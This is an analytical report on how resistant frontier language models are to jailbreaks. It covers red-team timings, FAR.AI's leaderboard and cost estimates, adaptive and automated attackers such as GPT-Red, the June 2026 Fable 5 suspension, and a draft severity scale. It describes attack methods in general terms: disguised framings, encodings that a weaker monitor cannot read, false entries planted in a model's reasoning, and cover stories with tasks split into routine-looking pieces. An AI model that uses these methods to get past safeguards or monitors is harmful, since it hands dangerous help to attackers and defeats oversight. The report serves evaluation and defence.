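His main statistical evidence comes from a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. UK AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but the relationship was weak. Its R² was 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

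This is good evidence that capability alone does not make a model secure. It is much weaker evidence for investment, because the comparison doesn't measure what each company spent or built. The other 90% could also reflect chance or the particular attacks in the competition. GPQA is a narrow measure of capability, and Davies calls it flawed.

Comparing subjects on one model supports him better, because the model's general capability is the same in both tests. Even here, investment may not explain the whole difference. UK AISI notes that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. A request for help with a biological weapon seldom has an innocent purpose, whereas security professionals look for software vulnerabilities every day. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of harmful examples in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had worked on both.

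GPT-5.6 Sol was the newest and most capable of three OpenAI models, but it was slightly less reliable at refusing the most severe biology requests. It responded safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5 and 96.1% for GPT-5.4. It was also much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions, so OpenAI may have accepted a few more unsafe answers in exchange. Either way, the result depended more on training choices than on capability.

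A more capable main model can even help an attacker. UK AISI gives the example of a conversation in a language or encoding that the main model understands but a weaker monitor does not. A company could create this gap by accident if it improves its main model but not the monitor.

Capability and investment are also harder to separate than Davies's contrast implies. Anthropic found that larger classifiers resisted attacks better, and Wu and Wei found that probes usually work better on larger models. A company has to choose to build these defences, but how well they work depends partly on the capability of the underlying models. Davies's claim holds up as a statement about the main cause of recent gains, but nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

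### What the hours leave out

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The 42-fold difference between the older and newer models is especially hard to interpret because his team used a publicly known attack on the older one. The 10 minutes include finding and applying that attack, but not inventing it. On the newer model, the team had to develop a new jailbreak. If the older model's developer had blocked the public attack, breaking that model might have taken hours too.

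The UK government's description of the change as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations is broader than the evidence. UK AISI compared two systems on one subject, and it says progress elsewhere was much more limited. It measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, which doesn't establish whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. For its comparisons across subjects and developers, it used a stricter standard that required answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

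Luck matters as well when each figure rests on so few searches. Suppose that two models are equally secure and that a tester has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. Let *T*<sub>A</sub> and *T*<sub>B</sub> be the times that the tester needs for models A and B. The probability that B takes at least *r* times as long as A is

P(*T*<sub>B</sub> ≥ *r* · *T*<sub>A</sub>) = 1 / (1 + *r*)

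This gives 1 in 11, or about 9%, for the tenfold gap between developers and about 3% for the thirtyfold gap between subjects. The thirtyfold gap is therefore better evidence of a real difference, but neither ratio is precise. Davies also probably chose examples that made his points clearly, and a large gap is easier to find among many models than between two picked at random.

Testers also gain experience. Davies's team had been practising for two years by the time of his talk, and he says its attacks have become more sophisticated with every advance in defence. OpenAI notes that many red-teamers at the four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month carry knowledge and techniques over from one launch to the next. A model that takes a practised team seven hours might have taken the same team much longer two years earlier, so the hours needed could stay flat even as defences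 improve.

Privileged access shortens the search further. While UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, OpenAI disabled the system that bans accounts. By the end of testing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags before it found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who did this. The number of hours spent doesn't reflect that risk, although an attacker with several accounts could spread the flags among them. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

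Finding a jailbreak took seven hours, but someone who obtains a finished one may need almost no time to search and can use it on many requests until the developer repairs the system. This is one reason red teams keep their methods private. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurements or checking whether two teams would need similar times.

Automation may make expert hours a less useful measure of attack effort. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method for developing universal jailbreaks against some of the best-defended systems. FAR.AI instead estimates the cost of an attack in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that this cost varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models in July 2026.

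## Automated attacks and comparisons across developers

A skilled red-teamer can test only a few systems at a time and improves with practice, so two models rarely face the same person at the same level of skill. A program can send the same attacks to every model and record the cost of each attempt. This allows a fair comparison between developers and shows how much it costs to find a jailbreak. Automation may also let more people attack models, because someone with a good tool and some money needs less skill.

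Automated attacks can be static, with text fixed in advance, or dynamic, with text that the program revises after each response. UK AISI's automated method for finding universal jailbreaks is dynamic, so it needs to query the live system repeatedly. These queries cost money, and developers may notice them by monitoring activity across accounts.

### FAR.AI's test of four developers

Between late June and mid-July 2026, FAR.AI used only static attacks to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and reworked most of them because developers tend to block the exact wording of a popular jailbreak.

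Of the 67 techniques, 23 are ways of framing a harmful request. The other 44 strengthen the framing, change the form of the text or add a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 framings, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Every model was tested on the same 1,500 combinations.

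The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half stated a harmful aim openly, and the other half asked for technical details that have few innocent uses.

Running every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so FAR.AI worked in stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests in each domain and kept it for that domain only if it succeeded on at least four. The combination then had to succeed on half of 24 new requests. FAR.AI ran those that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain and called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%). An automated grader counted an answer as a success only if it was relevant, complied with the request and contained at least half of the harmful details in a rubric.

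| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5 (77% compared with 6.3%) and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro (46% compared with 1.8%). The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

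Random search was still good at showing where a model was weak. FAR.AI compared the success rates of random and expert combinations in five domains on each of the two weaker models. Both sets of success rates put these ten cases in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). FAR.AI concluded that the expert had exploited the same weak points more effectively. The agreement is partly built into the test, though, because the expert chose from the same 67 techniques as the program, so neither could have revealed a weakness that needs a different technique.

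### What one jailbreak in the count represents

The 448 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 represent fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, because FAR.AI counts every combination that is universal in at least one domain, even if it differs from another in only one detail. The expert used the same favourite techniques with many of the 23 framings, so a single gap in Grok's safeguards could account for many of the successes.

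FAR.AI corrects for this in its more detailed cost estimates, though not in the counts. It measures the overlap ρ between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques they use between them. If each uses four techniques and they have three in common, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. For *n* equally effective jailbreaks that all overlap by the same amount, the formula reduces to

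effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With an overlap of 0.6, ten jailbreaks count as about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred count as about 1.7. Real overlaps vary between pairs of jailbreaks, but the example shows how little a long list of similar jailbreaks adds. The counts are therefore better for ranking the models than for estimating how many repairs each one needs.

### How the price depends on the attacker

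The $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one but has to check that it works reliably, so FAR.AI also modelled an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, discards it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about 100 requests each until one combination passes. A less careful attacker would skip the eight-request check and run the full test on every combination.

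The table compares these estimates. The first row covers all domains together, and the others give the median across the five domains.

| Method of estimating the cost | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's spending per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 |
| Attacker who screens combinations first | $164 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Attacker who fully tests every combination | $925 | $3,300 | Over $14,200 |

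The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change a lot. The two strongest models cost at least 245 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 by the first method and at least 15 times as much by the last. FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap therefore depends on which attacker it assumes.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an even lower price of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, or $206 for an attacker who screens first. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. This conflicts with the full results, in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

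These prices exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's tools and the expert's time. FAR.AI regards them as a way to compare models and does not claim that an outsider could break Grok for $58. It did not check whether the answers were accurate. Anthropic's earlier tests found that some disguises make a model's answers worse, but FAR.AI cites newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable.

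### What 1,500 failures can exclude

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all combinations are universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5. As with Anthropic's cyber bounty, the limit is the fraction that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none, here in *n* random combinations:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 1,500 combinations, *p* is about 0.2%. This limit applies to a mixture like FAR.AI's, in which an expert chose a third of the combinations. The 1,000 random combinations represent the whole collection better, and they give a limit of about 0.3%, or 300,000 combinations in a collection of 100 million. FAR.AI's result therefore doesn't rule out many thousands of universal jailbreaks against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among combinations of the same 67 techniques, although there may be none.

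The test does show that these two models are far less vulnerable than Grok 4.5. If even 1% of combinations like the expert's worked on Fable 5, testing 500 of them would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one that worked.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same reasoning. Where FAR.AI found no jailbreak, it calculated the cost as if the expected number of jailbreaks were about three, the highest number that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none. It used this figure for every such case, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure therefore depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, and readers cannot use it to tell which of two unbroken models is stronger.

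FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The calculation supports a weaker claim about the average cost. If the average were $14,200, an attacker trying combinations in random order would have about a 63% chance of finding a jailbreak for less.

The grader's errors also make the absence of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini weaker evidence than it looks. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every technique, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48, short of the 54 it needed. The problem is probably smaller for the most effective jailbreaks, because FAR.AI did find ten universal ones for biology on the older Grok 4.3.

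In the same check, however, the red-teamers found no successful jailbreaks among 200 randomly chosen answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The grader is therefore unlikely to have missed many successes on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### Blocking before the model answers

FAR.AI also sent every request without a jailbreak and recorded how many each service rejected before the model wrote anything. Fable 5's service rejected all of them. The other three services rejected between 81% and 100% of the biology requests, and biology was the only domain in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. Google's service rejected none of the cyber requests, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks on Gemini for cyberattacks.

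This pattern fits the view that separate checks have become the main obstacle for attackers, but early blocking cannot fully explain it. OpenAI's service rejected less than 3% of the chemistry requests at this stage, yet no combination was universal for chemistry on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped the attacks. SpaceXAI's service rejected 39% of the plain chemistry requests, but its model was still easy to jailbreak once the requests were disguised.

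Grok's results also show that a developer can improve safeguards in one domain without improving them in others. Between Grok 4.3 and 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks the expert found for biology fell from ten to none. In the other four domains, FAR.AI found about as many as before, or more.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, with the results. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably get practical help with the five kinds of harm. The standard leaves out dynamic attacks, so a model could meet it and still be vulnerable to UK AISI's method. FAR.AI intends it as a minimum, and *AI Security Leaderboard* states that meeting it does not guarantee a secure model.

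Failing to stop the listed attacks is more informative than stopping them, because at least two developers already resist them. FAR.AI recommends that the other developers monitor the model's reasoning and internal activations, add independent checks on requests and answers, train the model to prioritize system instructions over a user's, and test techniques in combination. Anthropic and OpenAI have built much the same layered design, and FAR.AI attributes its strength to more than a year of repeated testing and repair.

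FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, has worked on such attacks for a decade. Until recently, he was fairly pessimistic about defending models against people who want to use them to cause great harm, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

FAR.AI wants governments to use the standard when they buy AI systems and decide which models to test. An attacker whom one company blocks can try another company's model, so a strong safeguard on Fable 5 gives limited protection while a comparable model is easy to break. Attackers also have options beyond the four models on the leaderboard. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain it tested. One public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked without changes. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write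 the leaderboard's harmful requests.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release and revise the standard from time to time. In mid-November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July results, though developers had by then replaced several of the models covered.

### Other rankings

Other organisations have reached partly similar results. F5 (2026), a security vendor, added 16 models to its index in August and ranked Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest. Because the two tests used different methods, their agreement makes it less likely that either ranking is due only to the attacks chosen.

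Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models. It tests 54 with jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 59% on Gemini 4 Neon and 19% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, as iAfrica reports.

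FAR.AI and Gray Swan both work with companies they rank. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for developers, according to AI Frontiers, which published an article Gleave co-wrote. Gray Swan ran Anthropic's cyber bounty, though it says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. These ties don't show that either ranking is biased, but a company that has already fixed weaknesses FAR.AI found may be better prepared for FAR.AI's next test than for another group's.

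### Adaptive attacks on Claude models

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, but in a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Nicola Franco (2026) got hundreds of harmful answers from both. His paper, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, is a revised version of the red-team study of the two models. He tested them together and added Fable 5.1 some months later.

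The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud and cybersecurity. An open model without safety training wrote most of the attacks. Five models from different companies then evaluated each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

| Attack and requests counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
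| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive rewording, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| One persuasive rewording, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Static disguises, all attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

These successes are consistent with FAR.AI's result because the studies defined success differently. Franco counted each request separately, so an attack that worked on one request about fraud was a success even if it would have failed on all others. FAR.AI required a single technique to work on most requests about weapons or cyberattacks. Together, the studies suggest that Anthropic's models resist broad jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects much better than narrow jailbreaks in other subjects.

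Cybersecurity is a partial exception to the general weakness. When attacks combined adaptive search with persuasion, 9.2% of cybersecurity attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8, compared with 0.3% on Fable 5 and 1.2% on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's stronger cyber safeguards may explain the lower rates on the Fable models, but Franco did not test the layers separately.

The second row of the table shows that Fable 5 gave no response to 44% of the adaptive and persuasive attempts. When it did respond, adaptive search worked about as often as on Opus 4.8. Much of Fable 5's advantage against adaptive search therefore comes from not responding. A user is still safer when the model does not answer, but a developer who made it less cautious might lose that benefit.

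The models differ more clearly under persuasion, and the newest, Fable 5.1, did worst. This may be partly because Franco used a newer attacking model against it, and he considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size. The result also depends on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. If two had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have had the highest overall attack success rate, though Fable 5 had the lowest at every threshold.

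Franco calls the rates lower bounds because the judges never reviewed successful attacks that the first automated scorer missed. However, he did not model the full set of production safeguards, such as output filters and monitoring, and says these would reduce the attacks' real-world success. The results are therefore a better measure of the models' own resistance than of the resistance of Anthropic's complete system.

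### Training a model against an automated attacker

Developers can also use automated attacks to improve a model before release. In July 2026, MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* described GPT-Red, an OpenAI language model that attacks other models during their training. OpenAI used it mainly to counter prompt injection, the problem that Riley Goodside demonstrated in 2022.

GPT-Red started as a model with no training in hacking. OpenAI trained it in a loop with several other models, where it learned to attack them and they learned to resist. They practised in simulated settings that included web browsing, email, calendars and code editing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which gave the defenders new examples to learn from. Because the attacks change with the defence, this method avoids one weakness of a fixed test set.

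OpenAI tested GPT-Red, an automated attacker, by repeating a 2025 exercise in which people looked for weaknesses in an earlier version of GPT-5. GPT-Red found effective attacks more often than the people did. It also got a vending-machine agent built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, to change prices and cancel a customer's order.

One of its discoveries was a way to insert false entries into a model's written reasoning, so that the model treated an outsider's claim as something it had already checked. Researchers outside OpenAI found a very similar attack around the same time. The attack works because a model can misjudge where text came from, a weakness that Ye and colleagues studied.

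The main evidence that training against GPT-Red helps comes from a comparison of two OpenAI models. More than 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained this way.

This is a large improvement, but the comparison favours the newer model, GPT-5.6, because it was trained against the same attacker that supplied the test. It may do less well against people or programs that attack differently. The two models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI's figures do not isolate the effect of this training. Even on this test, up to about one in five of the strongest attacks still worked, and an attacker can try more than one.

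OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, so outsiders will struggle to check the figures. Jessica Ji, an AI security analyst at Georgetown University, called the results "very promising" but expects human expertise to remain important. GPT-Red is poor at attacks that develop over a conversation or use images. OpenAI's human red-teamers still find attacks that it misses, and the company has begun giving these to GPT-Red so it can search for variations.

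## Jailbreaks reported in deployed systems and how their severity is rated

In bounties and laboratory tests, the testers decide in advance what counts as a success. When somebody finds a jailbreak in a deployed product, there is no such rule, so the developer, the finder and sometimes a government have to judge how serious it is, often within hours. In June 2026, a disagreement over one jailbreak ended with the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

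### How the US government suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available, with much stronger safeguards. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards, and participants in its bounty had found no universal jailbreak.

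A prominent jailbreaker who calls himself "Pliny the Liberator" publicly claimed a jailbreak. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that he used disguised characters and fictional stories. Anthropic dismissed his demonstration as only getting past the model's own refusals. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Later that month, Anthropic defined a jailbreak more broadly, as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and counted refusal training among those safeguards. By that definition, Pliny may well have found a jailbreak, though not a dangerous one.

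Amazon's researchers had separately found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it had commercial reasons to keep Fable 5 available.

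Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. and was told to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat". The caller gave no further details, according to the source. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked for a withdrawal without explaining what they had seen.

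At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive that placed both models under export controls. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

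The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases.

### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

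Anthropic mainly argued that Amazon's technique had produced nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and calls the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find them too, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code that Fable 5 had produced in one case.

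Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She thinks every AI model needs to help defenders in this way.

The government was more concerned about the model behind the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none had reached Mythos's level. If a simple method made Fable 5 search for vulnerabilities, an attacker might use the same method on much harder targets than Amazon's researchers had.

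Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't show how much of Fable 5's skill the technique made available, because weaker models can also find simple vulnerabilities. A better test would use the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but neither of its accounts describes such a test.

A source familiar with the government's thinking also objected to Anthropic's attitude, saying the company dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have avoided the suspension by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic replied that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

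Amazon and Anthropic may have agreed on what the safeguards were for. HKU SPACE's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, apparently a repost of Amazon's own statement, describes keeping "deep vulnerability research" from adversaries as the safeguards' most important objective. Anthropic likewise wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that other models would miss. Amazon has not publicly explained why it thought its finding was urgent, and says it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

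Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. The company ran the comparison with weaker models, measured the 99% figure and gave Moussouris the report. It also says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement would be significant support, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't claim that.

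The government's decision to lift the controls suggests it was satisfied, though not necessarily with the classifier alone. Anthropic had also promised to give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, notify it of significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for its research.

### The safety margin and its price

Many cybersecurity tasks are dual use, meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. A company might search its own code for vulnerabilities in order to fix them, and a criminal might search the same code in order to break in. In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish:

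| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
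| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing existing malware | Allow, apart from false positives |

A classifier will put some requests in the wrong category. If Anthropic set the threshold exactly where high-risk use begins, any high-risk request that looked slightly safer than it was would get through. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold lower, so the classifier also blocks much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. These extra blocked requests make up the safety margin.

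Because of the margin, an attacker who gets a request just past the classifier may only get the model to do something Anthropic would have been willing to allow. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and considers it less serious than a narrow harmful or universal one. The company says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was minor.

Amazon's finding mostly fits that description. Finding vulnerabilities that weaker models can also find is low-risk, but writing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks their automatic generation. Amazon's technique therefore seems to have gone beyond the margin at least once, by Anthropic's own categories. The exploit was probably not dangerous if Haiku 4.5 could write it too. Anthropic did not mention the exploit on 12 June but disclosed it in its 30 June account.

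The categories also depend on information a classifier may not have. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other models could find it and high-risk if they could not, but a user might type the same request in either case. People may not know how hard the vulnerability is to find until the model has found it.

A wider margin blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless security requests and 100 harmful ones in a day. With a narrow margin, its classifier blocks 1% of the harmless requests and misses 10 of the harmful ones. With a wider margin, it blocks 5% and misses 3. The wider margin therefore stops 7 more harmful requests but blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 570 for each harmful request stopped. This might be worthwhile if the harmful requests could lead to an attack on a hospital, but hardly if most were for routine scans.

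These numbers are invented, but Anthropic acknowledged on 12 June that many users found the safeguards too broad. When a Resilient Cyber writer asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifier moved him to Opus 4.8. Professional penetration testers, who attack their clients' systems with permission, do work that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block.

The classifier that Anthropic added after the suspension flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic has not published how many more. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right about Amazon's technique, the new classifier adds inconvenience and very little security. It is much more valuable if the government was right, because it keeps the requests away from a model that might find far more vulnerabilities.

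The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. An attacker may find another method, as Kevin Liu did after Microsoft blocked his first wording against Bing Chat. Anthropic trained its classifier to recognise the underlying behaviour, which should cover more variations than blocking particular words. However, it has not published a success rate for new variations.

### Whether real attackers need expert methods

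In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by attackers who wanted the model to do work for them, whereas Pliny and Amazon's researchers were looking for weaknesses. Anthropic linked the attackers to the Chinese state and said they had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into organisations around the world, succeeding in a few cases. The attackers claimed to be doing legitimate security testing and divided the operation into small tasks that looked routine.

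This jailbreak required much less skill in manipulating AI than the attacks that take expert teams many hours. A false identity is a simple form of role-play, which jailbreakers were already using in 2022. The attackers also faced an easier target, because the classifiers in Anthropic's published tests up to then covered weapons, not hacking. The attackers presumably knew a lot about hacking, but expert hackers may know little about jailbreaks.

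The campaign is therefore good evidence that serious attackers don't need expert jailbreaks when a cover story works. It is weaker evidence about Fable 5, whose classifiers are meant to block penetration testing regardless of who asks for it. An attacker could still benefit from dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces, since each might pass as debugging. A developer has to look across many exchanges to catch this. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and says the policy has hurt its goodwill with customers.

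Attackers can also turn to a less guarded model than Fable 5, on which FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak.

Developers' monitoring may provide better data on real attackers. Anthropic's ARiES system scores accounts that misuse its models by combining the threat an attacker poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The threat score, worth up to 35 points, depends on how clear the attacker's intent is, how skilled they are and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades their technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Such scores could show whether most detected attackers are experts or amateurs, but they leave out anyone skilled enough to escape detection.

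### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic argued that the June dispute had been hard to resolve partly because there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Software security already has a standard for rating vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

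An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first, capability gain, measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to tell which parts work.

The second axis, breadth, measures how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization reflects how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets 0.

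The assessor adds the scores for capability gain (*C*), breadth (*B*), ease of weaponization (*E*) and discoverability (*D*):

total = *C* + *B* + *E* + *D*

A table then converts the total into a provisional level. If *C* is 0, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and an SQL injection example of the sort found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

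Adding the scores suits a scale on which each level is several times worse than the last. If every extra point multiplies the danger by some factor *b*, the danger is proportional to *b*<sup>*C* + *B* + *E* + *D*</sup>. But addition also means that a point counts equally on every axis. A jailbreak with scores of 4, 0, 1 and 1 has the same total, 6, as one with scores of 1, 2, 1 and 2. The first might give an expert a powerful new attack on one target, while the second gives novices modest help with several, and a government might want to respond to them very differently.

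Anthropic partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the provisional level, though never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to fix it, or if combining it with another jailbreak makes it much worse. This rule stops a developer from lowering the level after a jailbreak receives a high total, but it does less to prevent a developer from giving low scores in the first place, especially for capability gain.

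### Why the same output can lose its severity

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, software that many other programs use to record events. Researchers discovered the vulnerability in November 2021. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable at the time. Attackers could use Log4Shell to steal data or install ransomware, and its CVSS severity score is 10, the maximum.

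In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, someone in December 2021 jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find the Log4j vulnerability, which the example assumes no other tool could have found then. An assessor might give the jailbreak 4 for its large capability gain, 0 for breadth because it worked on one vulnerability, 2 for ease of weaponization and 1 for discoverability. The total of 7 might understate the danger, and the assessor could then raise the level because Log4j was so widely used.

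If someone used the same jailbreak today and got the same output, the capability gain would be 0, because Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it. The other three scores would still add up to 3, but a capability gain of 0 makes the rating CJS-0.

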